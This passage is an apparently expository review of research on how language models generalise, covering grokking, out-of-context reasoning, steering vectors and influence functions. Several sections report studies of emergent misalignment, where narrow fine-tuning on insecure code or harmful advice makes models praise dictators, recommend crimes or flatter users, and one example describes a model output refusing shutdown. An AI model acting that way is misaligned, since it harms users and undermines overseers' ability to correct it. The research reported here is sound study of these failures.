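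This is a serious problem for the argument from compression. Everything a model learns about one copy also holds for the other, and the rule connecting them is simply to add a fixed number to each token. In terms of the earlier storage example, the access route takes almost no space and the amount of duplicated content is very large. The models also didn't have room to memorise their training text. With the usual 20 or so training tokens per parameter and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store about one bit for every six tokens. Training still didn't find the much shorter description that existed.

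Every token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. The embeddings of the two copies had surprisingly similar structures, and a linear transformation could largely map one set onto the other. But matching tokens did not end up with matching embeddings, so the models had learned the same structure twice without connecting the two versions.

To find out how much of a connection is necessary, the researchers forced part of each pair of embeddings to be identical. The score was 8.6% when the embeddings had 20% in common and 82.7% when they had 50% in common. The researchers also started each pair with identical embeddings and let training change them freely. The score was then 78.6%, so training had partly undone the initial connection.

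In natural languages, shared tokens explain part of the gap. Replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary translation, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the smaller model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same treatment raised the Russian score from 1.9% to 23.3%. With a shuffled dictionary, which shares the tokens but not their meanings, the Arabic score was only 3.0%, and writing Arabic in Latin letters didn't help.

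These controls limit what extractability can explain. Latin letters and shuffled English words should both make Arabic harder to tell from English, yet neither produced much sharing. In Blum and colleagues' experiments, obscuring the language did increase sharing, but the names and answers already had the same tokens and meaning in both languages. Perhaps a model needs some overlap like this before obscuring the language makes a difference.

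Directly aligning the activations of translated passages during training also failed, scoring 2.5%. Similar activations may therefore not be enough to make facts available in both languages, although this method aligned activations for whole chunks of text, not for particular facts.

Another attempt mixed languages within a document by swapping words for their translations, and scored 2.2%. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, report that a similar method does improve transfer. But they studied tasks such as scientific and commonsense reasoning, which may benefit from the general improvement that training on one language brings to another. Gaber and colleagues also saw some of this improvement. Adding Arabic text made their model slightly better at predicting English, though hardly any facts carried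 over.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed facts from the training data instead of adding them. The researchers took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had deleted every mention of the people and things they would ask about. Very few of the English facts were then available in Persian, and those that were tended to be general. Facts about Persian subjects transferred even less often.

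These results come from fairly short training runs on two languages. Gaber and colleagues also made sure that no document appeared in both English and Arabic, whereas the web contains many translations. Large commercial models contain features that respond to the same content in many languages, so the barrier is evidently not absolute.

### Model size, memorisation and grokking

None of these experiments found more sharing in smaller models, which counts against the argument from limited capacity. Size made little difference in the experiments with invented languages or two copies of English, and the larger model shared more between English and Arabic.

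A model's capacity affects whether it memorises examples before it learns a rule, as happens in grokking. Song and Ye trace grokking to 2022, when Alethea Power and colleagues described it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does modular addition. They found that its method had started to form before performance on new problems improved, so the network changed more gradually than the test results suggested.

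Larger models can also memorise more. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found this by training models on random answers to all 12,769 addition problems for one modulus. Morris and colleagues later found a similar result with random strings.

Memorising slows down well before a model runs out of space. In the experiments of Song and Ye, the time that models took to memorise random answers grew exponentially with the fraction f of capacity that the answers would fill, at roughly

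12 × exp(11.1 f) passes through the data

Filling a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes, but filling half took about 3,100. This helps explain why models with spare capacity often learned the rule first. More data has a similar effect. In the tasks with the most problems, no model size reliably memorised before it generalised.

The smallest successful models also show that a general solution can be shorter than a list of answers. With a modulus of 113, the training set had 6,328 division problems. Storing their answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters by Song and Ye's estimate. The smallest models that solved nearly all the problems, both those in the training set and new ones, had slightly fewer parameters than that. They were too small to store the full list, so they must have learned something more compact.

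This is good evidence that gradient descent can find one rule that covers thousands of examples. But all those examples have the same format and use the same tokens, so they are not distant data.

### Filling in a missing fact

The examples above don't explain why a network would connect two facts when it could store them separately. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces one reason to a small detail of the transformer's design. In an attention layer, a value matrix extracts information from a token, and an output matrix turns that information into a contribution to the prediction. Nothing happens between these two steps, so the layer could compute exactly the same things with a single matrix, the product of the two.

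Their task involved 80 people, four in each of 20 cities, who each spoke their city's language. The training data gave everyone's city, but the language of only one person in each city. The researchers trained a transformer with a single attention layer to predict these facts, then asked it for the languages of the other 60 people.

Both designs learned the training data perfectly. The one with separate matrices also got the missing languages right, but the one with a merged matrix was no more likely to give the right language than any other.

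An example much simpler than their setting shows why. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and all we know about Raul is that he lives in Paris. The matrix below records how strongly each person's name supports each answer.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training data fixes three of the entries but does not determine x. The value of x depends on which measure of the matrix's size training tends to minimize. One measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(3 + x²). Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. Here the nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

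| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, which leaves Raul without a language, while the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, which makes him a French speaker. At x = 1 the two columns are identical, so a single internal number can represent "Paris and French" for both people and both questions. Any other value of x requires a second number.

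Gradient descent minimises different norms for merged and separate matrices because it acts on the weights themselves. Once a network classifies its training data correctly, further training mostly makes the weights larger, and their proportions tend towards a solution that separates right from wrong answers with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a merged matrix, that sum is the square of the Frobenius norm. For separate matrices, the sum covers both, and its minimum for a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm. The bias therefore appears without explicit weight decay.

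Huang and colleagues prove that, with the smallest nuclear norm, the score of the right missing answer exceeds that of any wrong one by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of people per city whose language appears in training, and m_test is the number whose language does not. In the experiment, these are 1 and 3, so the right language has a lead of at least 0.58 on the held-out facts, while the training facts require a lead of at least 1. With the smallest Frobenius norm, the right language has no lead over the other languages. Only the ratio of m_train to m_test matters, so a few complete examples are enough.

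The proof assumes a simplified, linear form of attention that always gives the person and the relation equal weight. It also assumes that training takes very small steps and reaches a low loss, and that the space between the two matrices is large enough to hold the best solution. A further technical assumption excludes certain asymmetric solutions. For separate matrices, the theorem shows only that training converges towards a candidate for the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The researchers conjecture that it reaches the true minimum. When the attention weights are also trained, they prove that the merged design fails but not that the separate one succeeds.

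They also computed the solution with the smallest nuclear norm for a version with three cities. Each person's vector lies in a plane, and its direction indicates the person's city and language. The vectors for "lives in" and "speaks" are perpendicular to that plane and point in opposite directions. Adding "lives in" to a person's vector gives the city, and adding "speaks" gives the language. Both kinds of question therefore use a single variable, the direction in the plane, which is close to what the working test requires of a concept. However, the facts are linked by shared tokens, and two copies of English have no such link. Alice's name appears with both Paris and French, and Paris appears with both Alice and Raul.

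### False links

This mechanism has no step that tests whether a connection makes sense. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on facts about 100 fictional people in five groups. Everyone in a group shared two properties, such as a country of birth and a programming language, but the training data gave the second property for only four people per group. They then tested the models on the second property of everyone else. Inferring this from training examples that are not in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning.

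The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top position. A model that had learned only what type of answer to give, such as a colour, would average 2.

| Model | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
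| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models did almost perfectly when the cities were paired with their true languages, but they had probably learned those links in pretraining. The other columns are more informative because the researchers made up the pairings. In half of those 20 cases, the average rank was below 1, so the models had clearly learned the arbitrary link from four examples. In several others, they did little or no better than a model that had learned only the type of answer. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test result.

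The effect also appeared with real people when the researchers randomly paired their birthplaces with sports. There were ten of each, so knowing only the type of answer would give an average rank of 4.5. The five models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, although the result for Llama-3-8B varied widely between runs.

Huang and colleagues call these false links hallucinations and argue that they have the same cause as correct generalisation. That seems plausible, since these models also have separate output and value matrices, but a proof about one simplified layer can't establish it for networks with dozens of layers. "Hallucination" is also a slightly harsh word. If all four people from Brazil whose programming language is known use Assembly, it is reasonable to guess that the next person from Brazil does too, and the training data contained no exceptions to show that the link was accidental.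 A variable that connects two sets of facts may therefore reflect a coincidence in its training examples rather than a real rule or entity.

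## Fine-tuning on clues scattered across documents

Huang and colleagues trained models on text about fictional people. The text stated both linked facts for some people, and the models only had to extend the link to the rest. In a harder test, the training text never states the fact that the model must learn. Researchers choose this fact and write thousands of short documents, each with a little evidence about it. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the documents (train it a bit further), then ask it about the fact with none of the documents in the prompt. No single document contains the answer, so a model that answers correctly must have combined evidence from many of them.

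### Five hidden facts

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Connecting the Dots*, using five tasks. They mostly used GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 for comparison. Both are OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

| Task | Hidden fact | Evidence in one document | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | It is 16,900 km from Sydney | Which country is it in? |
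| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip came up heads | How likely is heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs come from x − 1 or 3x | Three inputs with their outputs | Which functions are in use? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

In the locations task, five code names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. One distance places the coded city on a circle around the known city. Two distances usually leave two possible points, and a third picks out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single document revealed too much about a coded city's location. They also added noise to the distances.

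After fine-tuning on about 5,000 documents per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to pick a typical food of the coded city, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The documents never mentioned food, so the model must have combined the inferred city with knowledge from pretraining.

GPT-3.5 could also write definitions for most of the 19 simple functions it had learned from examples. In a separate experiment, it did well even with functions that add or subtract unusual constants, such as x + 883. It could work out an input from an output, although it had only seen inputs followed by outputs. In the parity task, it gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

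The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't good at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could identify the coin from these probabilities alone for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

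### Failures, and learning from the prompt

Performance varied a lot between runs and between wordings of the same question. The models struggled with functions that both multiply and add. They were also poor at combining two hidden functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one after the other. (The baseline was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name.)

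The models were also much worse at estimating the coded city's distance from nearby places than from distant ones. A model that had fully replaced the code name with a single variable for Paris should know that the city is close to Brussels. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any they had seen in training. That seems likely, but it means that the models only partly used the inferred city even in the training task.

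The researchers also put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. With up to 200 documents and no room to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the locations, coins and parity tasks, and did worse on the other two than after fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned models must have learned the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling memorised documents and working out the answer when asked, since GPT-3.5 couldn't work it out even with the documents in the prompt. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because fine-tuning used thousands of relevant documents for each question, and a model may be able to use memorised text in ways it can't use text in a prompt. However, going from 10 to 200 documents in the prompt hardly helped.

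These documents all have nearly the same format and, in most tasks, repeat the same code name, so they are not distant data in the sense used here. They are distant from the test questions, which share little with them except that name. In the mixture task, which removes even the name, the models did poorly, although still better than the baseline. This fits the experiments with two copies of English, where models without shared tokens didn't connect the copies at all.

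In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of how they talk. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then filled a prompt with answers in one chatbot's style and asked the model for its name. The model could identify itself as Pangolin but did badly with the other two, and seeing answers in Axolotl's style made it less likely to say that it was Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so in these cases it was failing to connect a behaviour it recognised to a name it had learned.

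### A single added vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined how fine-tuning changed the internals of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used the locations and functions tasks, plus a third in which a model learns to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in made-up scenarios. The documents never label the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

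They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that adds its own output to a layer's. Their analysis went as follows:

- They trained an adapter on one layer only. At the best layer, it did about as well as adapters on all layers, or better. For functions and locations, adapters on all layers learned the training task but failed the test questions.
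- They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding almost the same direction whatever the text.
- They removed the adapter and added a constant vector in that direction. The model still generalised, although less reliably on the functions task.
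- They skipped the adapter and trained a single vector from scratch. This matched or beat the adapters on the test questions. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the code name.

This helps explain how the model can describe itself without observing its own choices. A vector that pushes the model towards caution in every prompt will affect both its choice between two lotteries and its answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

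To find out what a vector might stand for, the researchers compared it with the directions that the model's last layer uses to produce each token. For the cautious model, the closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reducing or lowering in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian, though the top ten also included the unrelated word "clarinet". One would expect a concept to span languages in this way. But the tokens closest to the Tokyo vector were only unrelated fragments, such as "teger" and "URI", and the vectors for functions were no easier to interpret.

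Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain these results. They suggest that the model already had an internal representation of caution, or of Tokyo, that many of its computations used. Training on one narrow task would then have produced a vector that activates this representation, changing the model's behavior on every other task that depends on it.

### Did the concept already exist?

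For the functions task, the researchers trained vectors for the same function from different random starts, and these had low cosine similarity with one another. If training simply found the existing vector for a concept, it should have found roughly the same one each time. The researchers also built the obvious candidate for that existing vector directly, by subtracting the activations for a code name from those for the real thing, such as "London" or "divide_by_four". This vector worked too, at least in early layers, but the learned vectors didn't resemble it.

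Different vectors can still have the same effect. Suppose later layers respond only to one direction, and two training runs each produce a vector of length 10 with 2 units along that direction. If the rest of each vector points somewhere unrelated and has no effect, the two vectors do the same thing even though their cosine similarity is 4/100, or 0.04. The learned vectors were no closer to the real vector for their own function than to those for other functions, so any shared part must have been small. The vectors may also differ where they enter the model but lead to similar activations in later layers. The best layer for one of the functions was the second, so there are many later layers where this could happen. The hypothesis that training finds one particular vector looks wrong if taken literally, but a looser version could still hold.

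Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the analysis to models that learn to write insecure code or to trick someone into saying a particular word. One vector again reproduced most of the effect. They then compared the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code in the same model and found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Low similarity alone means little, because two vectors for the same function can also be very different. It is stronger evidence that a vector from one task hardly worked on the other, where only 10 to 22% of the answers described the trained behaviour. So these models don't seem to have one general variable for describing themselves, and each vector may just carry its own trait.

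A larger study more directly supports the idea that fine-tuning builds on existing structure. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, using "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. The training data, which never mentioned continents, paired Paris with the crab as an emblem in an imaginary novel. They then tested whether the models would also pair Munich with the crab.

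Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could identify the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations for the place name. Across 70 relations, the classifier's performance predicted how well the new labels would spread, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the number of subjects and answers.

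The mistakes followed the same pattern. If a model gave Munich the zebra, it was in effect treating Munich as part of Asia, and such errors matched the classifier's top answers more often than they matched the model's own answers before fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze therefore distinguish active facts, which a model can build on, from inert ones, which it can only recall. The study is correlational because it did not manipulate how linear a relation was, but its results predict where generalisation will succeed and how it will fail.

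### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model far more broadly than intended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The model apparently learned the period from the names, which are only clues to it.

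The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues also discovered. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seemed to respond to what the code implied about its author.

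Such a spread does not always show a shared concept at work, as Terry's own experiment illustrates. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, to name favourite sports teams from the American South, and another to name teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. If the model had a variable linking a region's teams to its politics, the southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

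Both copies did change their political answers, sometimes drastically. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 almost every time, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. But the copies changed in much the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Terry suggests they may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. When asked to explain one rating on abortion, the coastal copy replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Someone who tested only one copy could easily have mistaken the shift for a political generalisation.

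### Looking for the cause inside the model

Several studies from 2026 investigate why emergent misalignment spreads. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model treats the bad data as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and updates a variable that it uses everywhere. In the second, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these also affect other behaviour, so no such variable needs to exist beforehand.

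To test this, Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning and had it process the same answers with two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing this part of its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that a structure that existed before fine-tuning can produce the broad misalignment, at least in this one model.

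It is less clear what the structure represents. Removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have made the model unable to act as a bad adviser of any kind. Removing it after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. In Nadaf's own runs with code, framing the code as educational didn't reduce misaligned answers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the model infers the author's intent.

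Nadaf also compared three models that other researchers had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The models' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, scoring 0.90 on an index of agreement, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Wang and colleagues' vectors for a single function agreed far less with one another. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the contrast is what one would expect if separate training runs can change a model in different ways and still shift the same internal variable.

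In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in four open models using sparse autoencoders. They compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, and looked for features that were more active in the first group. Some responded to sarcasm, manipulation or requests to drop all restrictions. Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 could make a well-behaved model misaligned when the researchers added them to its activations. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, more than the 35% from fine-tuning itself. However, the method only shows which existing features became stronger or weaker, so it would have missed any new feature that fine-tuning might have created.

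How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the context in which a model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on habits such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 standing instructions. The closer an instruction's activations were to those of the model's default assistant character, the more the habit tended to spread to other instructions. The correlation between distance from the default character and how strongly a habit remained limited to its training context was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

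Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it would by default, before training it to flatter under that instruction. The gap in flattery between this instruction and others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. First training the model to respond to the playful instruction as some other character instead, such as an amnesiac, had a smaller effect. These results support the idea that many contexts share a default character.

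How far a learned behaviour spreads can also depend on which layers are trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), models that learned to give unsafe medical advice also gave unsafe advice on home repairs. The rate of unsafe medical advice predicted the rate of unsafe repair advice along nearly the same curve in five different models, and changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved a model along that curve. Training only the first three layers spread the unsafe behaviour more than training only the last three, even when the models had learned the medical behaviour equally well. That could be because an early change reaches a variable that many later computations share, or just because it disturbs more of the network. Excessive flattery, however, spread equally far whether the first three or last three layers were trained.

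One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning picks a worse character from a set that stays intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Fine-tuning could easily do both, and the damage would look a bit like the confusion in Terry's models.

### From fine-tuning back to pretraining

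All of these models were trained on a large part of the web before the experiments began. GPT-3.5 already contained information about Paris, its food and its distance from Sydney, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to that information. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning did nothing more. In that case, the experiment shows that many tasks can use the model's information about Paris, but it doesn't show how pretraining brought that information together.

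The fine-tuning data is also far more concentrated than ordinary text. The model is trained on thousands of consistent clues about one city in a short time and in a fixed format. In pretraining, the clues to an unstated fact may be a handful of passages in different styles, separated by billions of words about other things. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the connection harder to learn, but add that the greater variety might help.

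Finding a structure before fine-tuning doesn't show where it came from either. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the structure could come from that stage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterward. This worked even in the version without instruction tuning, which suggests that pretraining supplies at least some of the relevant information, although successful prediction doesn't show what causes the differences in alignment.

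Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated their misalignment features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on such human-written pages produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers and a lot of incoherent text. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with much less incoherence. One of their interpretations is that fine-tuning ties a character already formed in pretraining to the assistant's role, and that pages of ordinary prose do this badly. They don't know whether the models' pretraining data included those pages, and a page that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

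A proper test would change the pretraining data and train the model again. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes such a test for grammar. The researchers estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a model's preference for grammatical sentences of a certain kind, and set aside those that demonstrate the rule directly. They then remove either the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences or a control group of the same size, and retrain from scratch. If the model gets worse only when the influential sentences are removed, the indirect clues contributed to its preference. To do the same for an unstated fact, researchers would need a model that has open training data, takes little enough compute to train several times, and is large enough to make the inference.

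## Tracing model behaviour back to training documents

Retraining a large model once for every document in its pretraining corpus would be too expensive. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, avoid retraining by estimating how much more likely a particular output would become if one document counted for slightly more in training. If the most influential documents have little in common on the surface, the output probably depends on distant data.

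### Gradients and curvature

Suppose f is the log-probability a model gives to some output, and L(z) is its loss on a training document z. The influence of z on the output is

−∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Training on z moves the weights in the direction −∇L(z), and ∇f is the direction that makes the output more likely, so the influence is large when these directions are similar. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in each direction.

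For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and training on z pushes them up by (1, 1). Raising either weight also makes the output more likely, so ∇f is (1, 1) too. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the influence is 1/10 + 1/1 = 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second weight. If we ignored the curvature, the influence would be 2, with half coming from each weight.

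Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's Hessian has more than 10²¹ entries, so they used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately. They left out the attention weights. They also searched only part of the training text, because calculating gradients for all of it would take as much compute as pretraining.

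More seriously, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large models never do. In practice, the method approximates how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on z while staying close to its current weights and predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local change, not against retraining from scratch. They expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of a model's representations. This is a serious limitation here because the formation of a shared variable could be such an event.

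### More abstract matches in larger models

The four models in that study had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one test output, an AI assistant refused to be shut down and said it wanted to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with this output but were about church history or Israeli politics. For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

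Another output was a joke answer that named Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The top 50 passages for the smallest model all contained keywords from the text, such as "Nickelback". The top 50 for the largest model contained political satire, fake news and parodies.

The researchers chose which examples to print, sometimes skipping higher-ranked passages, so the examples illustrate the trend but don't measure it. The difference mostly disappeared for simple facts, where even the smallest model's influential passages often contained the answer.

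The test across languages was more systematic, though it covered only two outputs. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages that most influenced each output, then translated the outputs into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

However, even the largest model was very sensitive to word order. The researchers made up a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote possible training sentences about it. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that put the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so the little influence they had came from the name alone.

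Translation showed the same effect. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. When each translation came before its English sentence, the influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent names it has already read, while its upper layers produce names it is about to predict, so an update to one encoding doesn't change the other. If so, the model lacks a unified representation of Zorald Pfaff even in this simple case. But they point out that full training might connect the two encodings in ways a local estimate can't detect.

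### Separate facts and shared procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's answers to different questions depend on the same documents. They studied two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and finding the slope of a line through two points for both.

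For each pair of questions, the researchers correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents. Scores for two questions from the same mathematical task generally had a clear positive correlation, so a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others. Scores were uncorrelated for most pairs of factual questions and for pairs from different mathematical tasks.

The mathematical questions also look more alike than the factual ones, which could by itself produce the correlation. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with control questions that had similar wording but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They still think some of the correlation came from how the models set out their steps.

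The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Times they found the answer to a mathematical question | 2 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 7.4% for the mathematical questions in the smaller model, which doesn't match two out of 40.) The sample did contain the answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents outside the top 500.

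The slope questions provide the best evidence about distant data. Documents that show how to calculate a slope were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The researchers identified seven such documents written in code and 13 with equations. Two of them, a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice geometry problem, differ in format and vocabulary but depend on the same rule.

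The main weakness is that the sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents outside the sample that contain the answers. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they found supports their view.

### Why shared influence is not enough

An influence score adds up a document's effects through all the weights, so it doesn't show which weights carried the effect. The scores for the JavaScript function and the geometry problem therefore don't establish that both documents trained the same internal variable for slope.

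Suppose a model has two weights, each with curvature 1, and raising either weight makes the right answer to any slope question more likely, with ∇f always equal to (1, 1).

| | Push from the code document | Push from the geometry problem | Influence of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Different weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

All the influence scores are 1 and would be the same for every slope question, so the correlations between questions would be the same too. In the second case, though, the documents could be training two separate mechanisms whose contributions add up only at the output. Shared influence shows that distant documents affect the same behaviour, but it doesn't show whether one internal variable carries the effect.

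### Grouping documents by gradient

Comparing the documents' gradients with each other would distinguish these two cases, because the gradients are parallel in the first and perpendicular in the second. In the small models trained on two invented languages, recall across the languages tended to be good when their gradients were similar.

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) used this idea to sort documents without first choosing an output. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 instructions with answers, computed each example's gradient, and broke the gradients down into 500 shared directions, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks down activations. A coherence score then measured how similar the gradients were within each group.

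The groups reflected the type of task rather than the topic. The most coherent groups covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. So examples about history and science can push the weights in the same direction if they require the same kind of answer. However, these tasks have formulaic answers, so the gradients may be similar partly because the answers look alike. Only 43 of the 500 groups had a coherence above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

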